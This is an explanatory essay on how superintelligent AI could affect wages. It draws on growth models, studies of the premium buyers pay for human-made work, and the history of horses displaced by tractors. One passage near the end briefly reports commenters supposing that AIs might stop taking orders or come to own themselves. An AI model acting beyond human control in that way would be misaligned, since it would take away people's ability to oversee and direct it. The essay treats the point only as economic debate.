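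Encouraging people to save more might not prevent wages from falling, as *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages* (Acemoglu, 2025) shows. More capital always raises wages if technology stays the same, markets are competitive and returns to scale are constant. But plentiful capital also makes it more profitable to invent machines that replace people. In the paper's growth model, a higher saving rate can cut wages at first and slow their later growth, although they still rise in the long run.

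### Outbid for machines

Wages could also fall with no shortage of land at all if, as Benzell fears, equipping AI paid better than equipping people.

Imagine that a person with a harvester can bring in 1,000 kilos of potatoes a day, while an AI with the same harvester brings in 5,000. Farms that use AI can pay almost 5,000 kilos a day in rent for the harvester. A human driver can pay at most 1,000, so she digs by hand and brings in perhaps 50. Building more harvesters doesn't help her as long as each new one also earns more with an AI operating it.

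In a simple model of how pay could fall, some firms use capital alone and others combine it with workers. In the second group, a third of income goes to the owners of capital. If capital becomes four times as productive in the automated firms, investors will supply it to the other firms only if it earns four times as much there as before. Capital per worker then falls to an eighth of its earlier level, and pay halves. If capital becomes a hundred times as productive, pay falls to a tenth.

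In this model, wages hold steady if the technology people work with improves about a third as fast as the technology of the automated firms. If automated firms become 30% more productive each year, human workplaces need productivity growth of about 9% a year, several times the historical rate. They might reach that rate, since AI could also design better tools for people, if anyone would pay for the designs.

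A driver who owned her harvester could rent it out for nearly 5,000 kilos a day and stop driving. Her labour would be worth as little as anyone else's, but she would be five times richer. The people who lose are those who own no equipment and have always used an employer's.

### Enclaves without AI

People who couldn't compete with AI might prefer to live apart from it. The Amish and the Inuit already live partly outside the modern economy, and larger groups could set up an AGI-free zone like Restrepo's.

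They would need land. Farmers in a village that rented its fields couldn't pay the 63-fold increase in rents from the example above. A village that owned its fields could stay, but by farming the land itself it would turn down 63 times as much rent each year as before. Some families would sell, and children who wanted farms of their own would have to buy land at the price outsiders would pay. A property tax based on market value could force out even those who wanted to stay.

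Savings would also leave the village, because a villager could earn a much higher return by investing in robots outside than by buying her neighbour a plough. The village would have to forbid outside investment or rely on loyalty, as Ricardo relied on English investors' attachment to home.

Enclaves could therefore work for people who already owned land and whose government protected their claim to it. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, have kept their land partly because India bars outsiders from the island. People with only their labour to sell would need an enclave most, but they couldn't start one because they would have no land.

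### When full automation raises or lowers wages

Most of these results depend on how closely AI can replace human labour (the elasticity of substitution between them, σ) and on the share of the economy's income that goes to inputs that can't expand alongside AI (s). With technology unchanged, more AI raises wages if σ is below 1/s and lowers them if σ is above it. The threshold takes the same form in *Automation and Aging*, where ordinary equipment is the fixed input.

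Adding AI that works somewhat differently from people makes human work more valuable, but it also leaves less of any fixed input for each worker, human or AI, which lowers wages. If only land is fixed and it receives 10% of income, the second effect is larger when σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour, is above 10. If equipment can't expand either, and the two together receive 40%, the second effect is larger when σ is above 2.5. The table shows how the wage changes when the stock of AI grows from 100 times the human workforce to 10,000 times.

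| Share of income going to fixed inputs | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 times | 2.5 times | No change |
| 10% (land) | 5.9 times | 1.6 times | Falls by 37% |
| 40% (land and equipment) | 1.6 times | Falls by 60% | Falls by 84% |

Restrepo's economy is at the top right, and Barnett's two cases are below it. Labour's share of income shrinks in every cell, even where pay rises. In the top left cell, it drops from 9% to 1% while the wage rises ninefold.

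Better technology would raise every figure in the table. A bigger economy might also be more productive because it allows more specialisation, in which case even perfect substitutes for human workers could raise wages. If investors moved equipment away from workers, the figures would be lower.

Of the three columns, the last fits superintelligence best, unless buyers care whether a person did the work. *Automation and Aging* considers an elasticity high enough to cut wages implausible, but it relies on estimates from economies in which machines still needed people. The choice of row is harder. Natural resources receive a fairly small share of income today, so Restrepo's assumption is a reasonable approximation for an economy not much larger than the present one. It becomes less accurate as the economy grows.

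### What a sudden arrival would change

If AI could suddenly do most work, factories, power stations and roads would not have had time to expand. The supply of equipment would be fixed for a while, like the supply of land, and the economy would be in the bottom row of the table instead of the middle one. A fall in wages would therefore be more likely and deeper than if the same abilities had arrived over decades.

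The fall could be temporary. Korinek and Suh also consider what happens when machines become able to do a large group of tasks but need special equipment, such as AI chips. While the chips are scarce, they earn very high returns, and each new batch lowers wages by replacing more people. Once there are enough chips to do all those tasks, further investment raises wages again. This recovery requires some tasks to remain for people. If full AGI arrived suddenly, new equipment could still lift wages from their lowest point, but it couldn't make labour scarce again.

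Retraining takes time as well. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* describes a hypothetical worker who trains for data centre construction and finds the work 90% automated before the course ends. It adds that when firms can't easily tell who is working hard, they often pay extra so that workers will be afraid to lose their jobs. If AI could monitor every worker cheaply, firms would have less reason to do this, even in jobs that machines couldn't do.

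Speed doesn't always hurt workers. If AI took over research first, technology might improve quickly enough to outweigh the crowding. With capital fixed and a hundredfold rise in labour, technology would have to improve 6.3-fold, and much of it would need new equipment before it raised anyone's output. Wages keep rising in Kording and Marinescu's fast scenario, but there people keep the physical jobs. They identify a fall in the share of workers in jobs that can be done remotely as an early sign, because in their model automation can't lower wages unless that share is falling. A fall wouldn't prove that pay was about to drop, because output might be growing fast enough to make up for it.

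## The view that people will go on paying for what humans make and do

In Restrepo's and Barnett's models, a worker can earn no more than it would cost to have a machine do her job. That limit holds only if buyers don't mind who does the work. Someone who wants to hear a person play the cello won't accept a robot instead, however well it plays or little it costs. The human-made premium is the extra amount buyers pay because a person, not a machine, made or did something.

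In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that this premium could keep labour a substantial part of the economy even after machines can make almost everything. He uses the term "relational sector" for work whose value depends partly on who does it, such as nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare, tailoring and live performance. He accepts that labour's share of income may shrink, but not that it will fall to zero.

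His first example is Starbucks, which automated more and more of the work of making coffee to improve its thin margins. It then decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that ceramic cups, good seats and handwritten notes on cups had persuaded more customers to stay. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the machines Starbucks installed could only make coffee, not offer hospitality.

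Ben Thompson makes a similar case in Stratechery. He is sure that most people will prefer human lovers to robots, so courtship will continue, and nobody will impress a partner with goods that any robot could make. He also hopes for a revival of beautiful buildings. He argues that builders could once put thousands of person-years into a cathedral because labour was cheap, and that they stopped when it became expensive. Such a revival would give people work, but only because their labour had become cheap again.

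### How cheap machine goods could move spending towards people

Suppose people spend half their money on things machines make and half on things people make or do. Machine goods then become 100 times cheaper relative to human ones. What happens to spending depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which here measures how readily buyers switch between the two kinds of goods. The human share of spending becomes

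1 / (1 + r^(1 − σ))

where r is the relative price of machine goods, which starts at 1 and falls to 1/100.

| σ | Machine goods bought for each human good (at first = 1) | Human share of spending | Human share if machine goods become 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |

If machine goods cost a hundredth as much as human ones and σ is 0.5, people buy ten times as many machine goods but spend only a tenth as much on them. In that case, the more cheaply AI makes things, the smaller its share of the economy becomes. Farming's share shrank in much the same way after machines made food cheap, because people can eat only so much. When σ is 2, people find so many uses for the cheap goods that they spend 100 times as much on machine goods as on human ones.

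In every row, a person who sells an hour of human service can buy 100 times as many machine goods with what she earns as she could before. Her standard of living could therefore rise even if human goods made up only 1% of spending, as long as she could still find customers at that price.

Imas relies more on rising incomes than on falling prices. He cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and then services to changes in what people wanted as they got richer. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. If AI makes everyone richer, he expects them to spend more like today's rich.

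Imas also thinks people want things partly because others can't have them. In an experiment he ran with Kristóf Madarász, the amount people would pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that some participants, chosen at random, would have no chance to get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. A factory can't satisfy this desire by making more copies, so he expects spending on exclusive goods to keep growing. But buying some exclusive goods, such as natural beaches and old masters, employs almost nobody.

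### Why output statistics could miss some of what AI adds

An industry's share of spending can fall while people depend on it as much as ever. Few Americans still farm, but everyone would starve without farms. If machine goods took 9% of spending, a 10% increase in their output would add only 0.9% to measured growth.

The size of past growth also depends on the prices used to measure it. Suppose people at first buy one human good and one machine good at $1 each. Later they buy one human good at $1 and ten machine goods at 1 cent each. At the old prices, their purchases have grown from $2 to $11, a 5.5-fold increase. At the new prices, they have grown from $1.01 to $1.10, or 9%. Most statistics offices update the prices regularly. If the change were gradual, updating them continually would give growth of 82%. With σ at 0.5, the buyers are also 82% better off.

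Even this method misses goods that had no earlier price. If AI invents a cure for a disease, the statistics include sales of the cure from the first year, but not the benefit of the cure becoming available. A free AI adviser adds nothing directly to recorded spending. If it replaces a $200 consultation, recorded spending falls by $200 until the customer spends the money on something else.

Computing shows that a technology can spread while its share of spending falls. In a June 2026 conversation with Imas and Philip Trammell, Patel pointed out that the number of transistors in the world has risen at least a trillionfold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has declined. Trammell offered a "pessimistic framing" of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. AI may have reversed this for now. Patel said that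 an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips existed, because more capable models had made computing time more valuable.

### Whether labour is a luxury in the long run

Trammell, in the essay for Forethought that compares human workers to Italians, begins with a model that favours Imas. A person's satisfaction u depends on machine goods K and human services L:

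u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so people in this model could live well without any human services. Suppose each person can have one unit of human services, while machine goods become more plentiful. If prices reflect what one more unit of each is worth to buyers, spending changes as follows:

| Machine goods per person | Share of spending on human services |
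|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

By the tenth unit, extra machine goods add almost nothing, so their price falls faster than their quantity grows. Labour is also a luxury in this model, meaning richer people spend a larger share of their budgets on it. At the prices in the third row, someone with less than 38% of the average income buys no human services, while a very rich person spends about five-sixths of her budget on them.

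Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, because machines will keep providing new kinds of goods. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting what people will buy once everything is cheap. They expect horses, cheese and yurts to become easier to produce and people to tire of having more of them. Songs will still need singers, so they conclude that people will eventually spend nearly all their money on singers. Centuries later, singers still receive a negligible share of spending. The economists were right that people would have enough yurts, but they couldn't foresee new goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of extra horses could replace.

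Coca-Cola controls the supply of its original drink and could have profited enormously if the only alternative had been unlimited 7Up. Instead, rivals invented hundreds of other drinks, and original Coke's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today. Trammell thinks human services would lose market share in the same way. Until now they have had the advantage that machines couldn't do what people do, and he doubts that being human would be enough by itself.

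Human company also takes up time. People spend more on films than on live theatre, though theatre tickets often cost more, and most would not sit through a dull play even for free. If machine entertainment became good enough, spending an evening with a human performer would mean giving up something much better. Trammell makes the same point about human cooking, which takes up appetite, and handmade furniture, which takes up room.

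Spending could also go to things that neither people nor factories can readily produce, such as minerals. Mining accounts for 1.2% of American output, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation together, which account for 1.1%. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6% of output. People and governments might also spend heavily on contests such as lawsuits, advertising campaigns and arms races, where each side needs more machines because its rivals have more.

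Finally, the rich might not want to buy much. Someone who enjoys owning more than his rivals will reinvest his income, and over time people like him will come to hold most of the wealth. Trammell writes that two such people competing over who owns more could, in principle, drive labour's share of income to zero.

### What Imas says in reply

Imas's main answer in the June conversation was that singers and ballerinas are the wrong jobs to look at. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and sees patients. If machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient, and people paid more to have a doctor do those two things, the doctor's job would belong to the relational sector. Medicine and teaching have grown enormously since the days of the Mongolian economists, so if they count as relational, that example looks much less damaging. But they grew while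 only people could do them, and nobody knows how much of that spending was for human company.

Imas also urged modesty about forecasts. Around 1820, Ricardo came to fear that machines would leave workers unemployed. He was right that machines would take over the jobs he knew, but in 2026 the employment rate of Americans of prime working age was close to its record high, set in 2000. Ricardo didn't foresee that people would use the money they saved to buy services. Imas said this wasn't obvious in advance, since they could have bought more machine-made goods instead, and he didn't offer it as proof that the same would happen again.

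Imas largely agreed with Trammell that if machines provide new kinds of goods fast enough and people don't, labour's share of income goes to zero however much people enjoy human services. Both cite research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods, but that technology has pushed labour's share down as the country has grown richer. Imas emphasises the first finding and Trammell the second.

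Imas and Trammell also disagree about what the habits of the rich can show. In his essay, Imas observes that billionaires buy handmade clothes and art although they could afford any machine-made product. Trammell replied in a comment that the rich of every period may buy human services only because nobody has yet invented something they would like better. For example, a medieval English lord's spending wouldn't tell you how much an American on $40,000 a year spends on human services.

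Imas had two answers to the problem of people who only accumulate wealth. He said tycoons have usually wanted admiration, which has led them to build libraries and buy things, and that they would have less reason to keep investing if returns on capital fell. Patel replied that past tycoons also died and left their money to heirs who spent it, which might not happen if people lived much longer. Imas said he had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptional people would end up with almost everything.

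When Patel asked whether tastes might change, Imas suggested that evolution would favour people who prefer human company, since they are more likely to find a partner and have children. That would take many generations, so it offers little reassurance about the first decades of superintelligence. Imas stressed that economists can't settle the question because they lack data on how readily buyers switch between human and machine goods. This is σ, which accounts for the difference between 91% and 1% in the first table. He wants researchers to offer people the same service with and without a human doing one part of it, and measure how much more they will pay for the human version.

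### What buyers pay for human-made art, writing and games

When asked, most people say they prefer human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The penalty persisted despite several attempts to reduce it.

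However, people can rate human work more highly without being willing to pay more for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 654 Americans read the first part of the same short story, written by ChatGPT. Half knew this, and half believed that an acclaimed author, Jason Brown, had written it. Those who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest but clear difference. But when readers could give up part of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending, the two groups' offers differed by only 0.2 cents. They were also willing to do about the same amount of typing for it. Asked afterwards, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing, yet even among them, who they thought had written the story made no significant difference to what they offered. The readers were already halfway through the story, so the author's identity might have mattered more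 if they had been choosing what to start.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested a larger market, with 1,025 participants in three studies. Amateurs and creative professionals designed simple computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. An AI model also designed games, but it gave the same agent only one instruction and could not test the result. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game for about a minute instead of a basic version, and 37 cents for a human-designed one. Professionals did better than amateurs but worse than the AI.

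Telling buyers who had designed each game made no measurable difference. The AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents more when they did. Adding that the human designer would receive the money didn't help either. However, an AI had written the code for every game, so buyers who value human work may not have thought of any of them as human-made. The designers were also strangers to the buyers, and the games lasted only a minute.

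The amateur designers had expected to win by 9 cents and the professionals by 17 cents. More than 80% of the amateurs were at least moderately proud of their games, and participants were willing to pay an average of 41 cents for the chance to design one. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that if AI took over such work, GDP would reflect the better games but not the designers' lost enjoyment. On this count, output statistics would overstate the gain from AI.

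The best evidence for a premium comes from Imas's own work with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid real money for physical art prints. A human-made print gained 44% in value when it was the only copy instead of one of many, while an AI-made print gained 21%. In the June conversation, Imas said that people valued the human print much more than the AI print when each was the only copy, and that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints. The latter claim doesn't match the 21% in his essay, but in both accounts buyers cared more about uniqueness when a person made the print. He thinks owning the only copy gives the buyer a connection to the artist that owning one of 500 doesn't.

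This might explain why Abel and Johnson found no premium, since nobody feels singled out by a digital story that anyone can copy. If so, the premium would be largest for original objects and personal services, and small for most of what writers, musicians and programmers sell.

Ben Thompson predicts that plentiful AI art will make human art more valuable. *When Machines Mimic, Don't Create*, from Columbia Business School, describes six experiments, run between 2017 and 2023 with 2,965 participants, that partly support him. People valued art more when the label said a person had made it. According to *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, the paper on these experiments, people also thought more of an artist's contribution to a joint work with AI if they had first seen art that AI had made alone. Participants judged labelled pictures, but in a market human artists also have to compete with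 a large supply of cheap alternatives.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied an online image marketplace that had begun to accept AI-generated pictures. In a sample of more than 3.2 million images from 62,000 producers, human-made images lost ground. As Stanford's business school explains, the buyers might be bloggers or businesses that need a picture for a pamphlet. They aren't looking for a connection with an artist. Much of today's paid creative work goes to customers like these.

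### What people want from human advice and care

When people seek advice, how much they prefer a person to an AI depends on the kind of help they want. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) asked people to rate how much they valued different kinds of support from someone close to them or from an AI. They valued emotional support more from a person, by 0.77 standard deviations, and reassurance about their strengths by 0.64. There was no significant difference for practical information. This would hurt advisers who mainly sell information, such as many tax accountants.

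Machines may be able to provide emotional support too. In a second study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a neutral AI or one that flattered them, and the flattering one provided the support and reassurance that people usually associate with friends. Friends don't charge for their time, so a preference for talking to them doesn't show that people would pay a stranger to talk with them.

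Professional carers still have an advantage. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) found that people rated human therapists above AI for emotional support, guidance on relationships and adapting to the individual. But people who thought AI could do these things were more willing to use it. If more people came to think this as AI improved, the therapists' advantage could shrink.

Personal preference matters too. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants chose whether to chat with a person or an AI, but some were given the other. The AI did better than people mainly among participants who had chosen it and got it. Its messages were equally empathetic whether or not participants had chosen it, so the difference was in how they received them. Some people might therefore pay for human comfort, while others would prefer a machine even at the same price.

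*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked what people would pay each month for AI agents that help with different parts of life. The median was $8.99 for help at work, $5 for physical health and $2 for mental health and emotional support. The low figure for emotional support may mean that people want a human for it, that they don't expect to pay much for it from anyone, or that free chatbots already give them enough. Carers' wages would depend on whether people choose human help over equally good, cheaper machine help, but none of these studies of advice and care offered people that choice with their own money at stake.

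### Whether the premium survives when buyers cannot tell

Buyers often can't tell human work from machine work. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, people who saw no label put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59.3% for AI games and 58.2% for human ones. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports from three studies that listeners enjoyed AI-generated music, and even preferred it, until they learned that AI had made it. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, readers gave higher ratings to the story labelled as human, but an AI had written that one too.

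The premium can survive this if buyers trust the label. Imas's art buyers responded to what the researchers told them about a print, not to anything they could see in it. Without trust, honest sellers may not be able to stay in business. Suppose a customer would pay $30 for a handmade bowl and $20 for an identical one from a machine. If she thinks half the bowls labelled "handmade" are fakes, she will pay $25 for one. A potter who needs $28 to cover her time and materials will then stop making bowls, so a larger share of the rest will be fakes and the price will fall further towards $20.

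Customers can avoid the problem by watching the work, dealing with someone they know or paying a third party to check. Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the new jobs he expects. Publishers already worry about their reputations, and in March 2026 Hachette withdrew a horror novel over concerns that AI had helped to write it. Live services are harder to fake because a patient can see whether a nurse is human, at least until robots look and behave exactly like people.

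### How many people the premium could employ

Imas points out that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. That figure includes workers whom customers wouldn't miss, such as hotel cleaners and school administrators. Trammell's figure for arts, entertainment and recreation covers too little, because it leaves out teachers and nurses. The true size of the relational sector is somewhere between the two, but that range is wide enough to support almost any conclusion.

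Pay in the sector would depend on how much the owners of machines spent on human services. In the earlier economy of 100 workers, AI raised output from $10 million to $100 million. If the workers own no capital, and spend half their pay on one another's services and half on machine goods, each dollar an owner spends on human services leads to two dollars of pay in total, because the worker who receives it spends 50 cents on another worker, who spends 25 cents on a third, and so on.

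| Share of owners' income spent on human services | Total pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9.1 million | $91,000 |
| 1% | $2.0 million | $19,600 |
| 0.2% | $0.4 million | $4,000 |

Workers would earn more than the pre-AI average of $60,000 if owners spent just a few per cent of their income on human work. It is uncertain whether they would. Patel observes that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. The sector would have many more customers if workers also owned capital, or if the state shared out the income from capital.

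Workers also may not receive the premium that customers pay for human service. If customers would pay a dollar more for coffee from a human barista, one who serves 30 customers an hour could bring in an extra $30 an hour. But if millions of former office workers also want to serve coffee, they will compete for the jobs until the wage falls to what the last barista hired will accept. Customers would then keep most of the value of being served by a person. Workers with rare talents or loyal customers would do much better.

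Customers' time also limits how many people can work in one-to-one services, because every hour of work takes up an hour of a customer's time. If half the population worked 35 hours a week as therapists, tutors and personal trainers, the average person would have to spend 17.5 hours a week with them. Teachers and waiters serve several people at once, so fewer of them are needed. With recordings, one singer can serve the whole world. Trammell warns that a few star entertainers could be the only reason labour's share stays up, while everyone else's pay shrinks relative to output.

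Imas's argument is also mainly about rich countries, where people could afford more human services as other things got cheaper. He is more worried about countries that make standard goods for export. If robots in America took over that work, a garment worker in Bangladesh would lose her foreign customers, and she couldn't switch to selling them in-person services, such as serving coffee, from another country.

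## What people pay for the work and products of other species

How people treat animals is the closest thing to a test of what a superintelligence would pay for human work, which experiments with human buyers can't show. In both cases, the buyer is far more capable than the producer. People rent honeybees, collect paintings by elephants and once depended on tens of millions of working horses. There are records of some of the prices, and of what happened to horses when machines took over their work.

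### Horses before and after the engine

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, new technology mostly made more work for horses. Canals made transport cheaper, because a horse towing a barge can move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart. People then sent far more goods, so horses were not left idle as some had expected. Railways destroyed long-distance coaching. Of the 29 daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, only one still ran in 1833. But horses were needed to carry goods to and from the stations, and according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

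Motor vehicles could make the short trips too. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924.

American farms switched later. Their horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). The table lists that paper's estimates of pulling power beside animal counts. For most years, the counts come from *The Horse and Mule Outlook* (Frame, 1927) and *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

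| Year | Horses and mules on American farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24 million | – |
| 1920 | Nearly 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | Under 3 million | 97% |

The price of horses fell much faster than their number. Frame reports that farmers received an average of $146 for a horse in 1910, $119 in 1920 and $78 in 1925. After inflation, a horse in 1925 was worth less than half as much as ten years earlier. In the part of the South that includes Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet the price of a horse had halved since 1920 because northern farms and cities were getting rid of theirs. Olmstead and Rhode found records of Caterpillar dealers in California who took horses in part exchange for tractors and shipped the horses south.

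Breeders soon stopped replacing the animals. Farms produced 88 colts for every 1,000 horses and mules in 1910 and only 34 in 1926. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that when the price of a horse fell by 10% relative to the cost of rearing one, the birth rate fell by 7% to 9%. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor. In 1940 slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. Csorba estimates that they took an average of about 40% between 1948 and 1958, mostly for dog and cat food.

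The fall in births supported the price of the remaining horses. Nobody breeds people for sale to employers, so a fall in the value of human work wouldn't reduce the number of workers in the same way. Pay would therefore fall further than it would if the number of workers also shrank.

New investment in farm power shifted away from horses well before most farms gave them up. By the mid-1920s, horses usually supplied only 15% to 30% of the pulling power that farmers added each year. Frame still wrote in 1927 that the horseless farm was not near, because every farm had a good deal of work that horses did more efficiently than tractors. This matched the farms he could see, and even in 1940, 53% of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while fewer than 5% had a tractor and no animals.

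In 1956 about a third of American farms still used a horse or mule for at least one day's work, but two-thirds of those farms used one on fewer than ten days that year. The animals mostly pulled light planters, ploughs and cultivators on small farms. Horses kept an advantage on ranches, where they could cross swamps and rough ground that stopped a pickup truck. According to Farmer Mac's *Pasture Prime*, a report on the horse industry, many ranchers have now replaced horses with off-road vehicles.

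The United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, and its farms had more of them than in 1960. Owners kept almost all of them for recreation. The jobs that remain for horses, such as racing and pony rides, tend to require "literally being a horse", as *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts it.

### Why cheap transport and cheap feed did not save them

The same essay gives the example of a horse that can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor that can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor gives up 10 ton-miles for every acre it ploughs and the horse gives up only 5, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. Each acre the horse ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. Suppose keeping the horse costs $1 a day.

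| Price of hauling one ton-mile | Value of the horse's day | Owner's gain after upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 10 cents | $1.00 | Nothing |
| 5 cents | $0.50 | A loss of $0.50 |

The horse ploughs the same acre in every row of the table and never loses its comparative advantage. Its work frees the tractor to do transport, so a day of that work is worth less when transport is cheaper. Railways made horses more valuable only because trains couldn't deliver to the door. As long as horses did the last mile, cheaper rail travel brought them more customers.

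Feed also got cheaper, which should have helped. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because of tractors. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. White calculates in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that horses and mules ate over a fifth of the food they helped to grow. Between 1915 and 1960, the cropland that fed them shrank from 93 million acres to 5 million, and farmers used the rest to grow food and fibre for people.

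Farmers had reason to give up horses because the whole cost of keeping one did not fall as fast as the value of its work. Cheap hay did not reduce the time people spent feeding, cleaning and harnessing a horse, some of it on days when the horse did no work. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that in 1944, compared with the years around 1920, tractors saved 940 million hours of field work and another 760 million hours of looking after animals.

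A worker could end up in the horse's position if AI made most of what she bought cheap but left housing expensive.

### How people differ from horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966 and was still warning of the same fate in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10%. Unemployment then fell, and most economists now dismiss the comparison. A paper on the Hoover Institution's website revives it, using the rise and collapse of horse numbers over about 6,000 years to argue that people could gain from AI at first and become obsolete later. The history of horses shows that this sequence is possible, but how likely it is for people depends on how much they resemble horses.

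Tabarrok (2025), in *What About the Horses?*, argues that human workers don't resemble horses much. He wrote the essay because many readers had brought up horses in reply to his claim that AGI would not make labour worthless.

Tabarrok first argues that AI may be a less complete substitute for people than engines were for horses. In his view, engines were about 100 times better than horses at all their tasks, so horses had nothing to specialise in. AI might be worth 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, and people could then specialise in economics. Even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution just under 2. Tabarrok accepts that imperfect substitution alone wouldn't guarantee good pay, because AI could make whatever people produce so plentiful that its price fell faster than their output rose.

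The history of the tractor doesn't fit his description of horses. Early tractors were good at ploughing but too heavy and too low to weed between rows of growing corn. The first that could, International Harvester's Farmall, appeared in the mid-1920s, and rubber tyres made tractors much more useful for haulage from 1932. For two decades, then, horses had a clear comparative advantage in the lighter jobs, which delayed their replacement. Machines also didn't need to be 100 times better to replace animals. Csorba cites a 1943 study of southern farms in which replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating cost of certain jobs by up to half.

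One of Tabarrok's critics argues that engines soon filled the demand in any job they did even slightly better than horses, because factories could make engines much faster than farmers could raise horses. The critic estimates that copying an AI takes about 20 minutes, so the supply of AI could also grow much faster than the supply of people.

Tabarrok also argues that people can use new tools, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. He expects people to move up a level as AI takes over their tasks, with graduate students running laboratories and everyone else running companies staffed by AI. People are more adaptable than horses, but horses also benefited from better equipment for a long time. They pulled reapers, mowers, planters and, from the 1880s, combine harvesters, each of which increased what a team could do in a day. The benefit ended when an engine could pull the same equipment. People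 can keep gaining from new tools as long as they are the best available operators, but a superintelligence would by definition be better, both at using the tools and at running the laboratory.

The comparison weakens his last argument least. Mechanised farming made people richer, but they spent very little of the gain on anything a horse could supply. The owners of AI, by contrast, are people who buy things from other people. A critic who rejected the rest of the essay conceded this point even for a world in which swarms of tiny machines could assemble themselves into workers who were better than any human. Another commenter replied that it holds only if the AI still takes orders, and a third pointed out that people own AIs now but some AIs may eventually own themselves.

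People can also vote to restrict the machines that compete with them. In the 1920s, the Horse Association of America blamed tractors for farm bankruptcies, but farmers kept buying tractors. The Amish did restrict them, and horses still plough Amish fields. One reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* joked that, to a horse, the Amish are "an aligned superintelligence", meaning one whose aims suit those in its power. Tabarrok expects laws that keep AI out of some occupations to help wages, though he thinks people would be worth hiring even without such laws.

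Several replies to him focus on upkeep, as Barnett's model does. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and an AI that was better at everything might run on only 10. The critics call the pay that covers a person's food a "biologically-imposed minimum wage". The economist Ben Golub objected that it is simply a cost. The distinction matters because people, unlike horses, can have other income. Someone living on dividends can afford to work for less than her upkeep.

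Tabarrok admits that his argument could fail. He worries most that robots will improve quickly while AI's intelligence stalls. Fairly expensive robots would then replace many workers without adding much to growth. Superintelligence would bring strong growth, but it would also remove many of the gaps in ability that his first argument relies on.

### What people still buy from animals

Nobody has built a machine that pollinates an orchard as cheaply as honeybees do. American almond growers paid an average of $209 to rent a colony in 2025, up from $181 the year before, according to USDA's *Cost of Pollination* (2026). They rented 1.63 million colonies. Growers of other crops paid much less, from $20 a colony for blueberries in one region to $114 for watermelons in another.

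These differences have little to do with how hard the bees work. Blueberry growers in one part of the country paid four times as much as those in another. Almond fees were not much higher than other fees until about 2005, when orchards began to expand rapidly. Choices' *Buzzing Toward Sustainability* adds that almonds bloom early in the year, need more colonies than other crops and yield honey that beekeepers can't sell. Almond fees are high because growers all want strong colonies when few are ready.

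The price of pollination also has a ceiling, like the wage in Restrepo's model. Almond growers spend about $310 an acre on pollination. If a machine could do the work for $100 an acre, growers would pay beekeepers no more than that for the same result. Trees that pollinate themselves would also lower the most that growers would pay, and some growers already plant almond varieties that need fewer bees.

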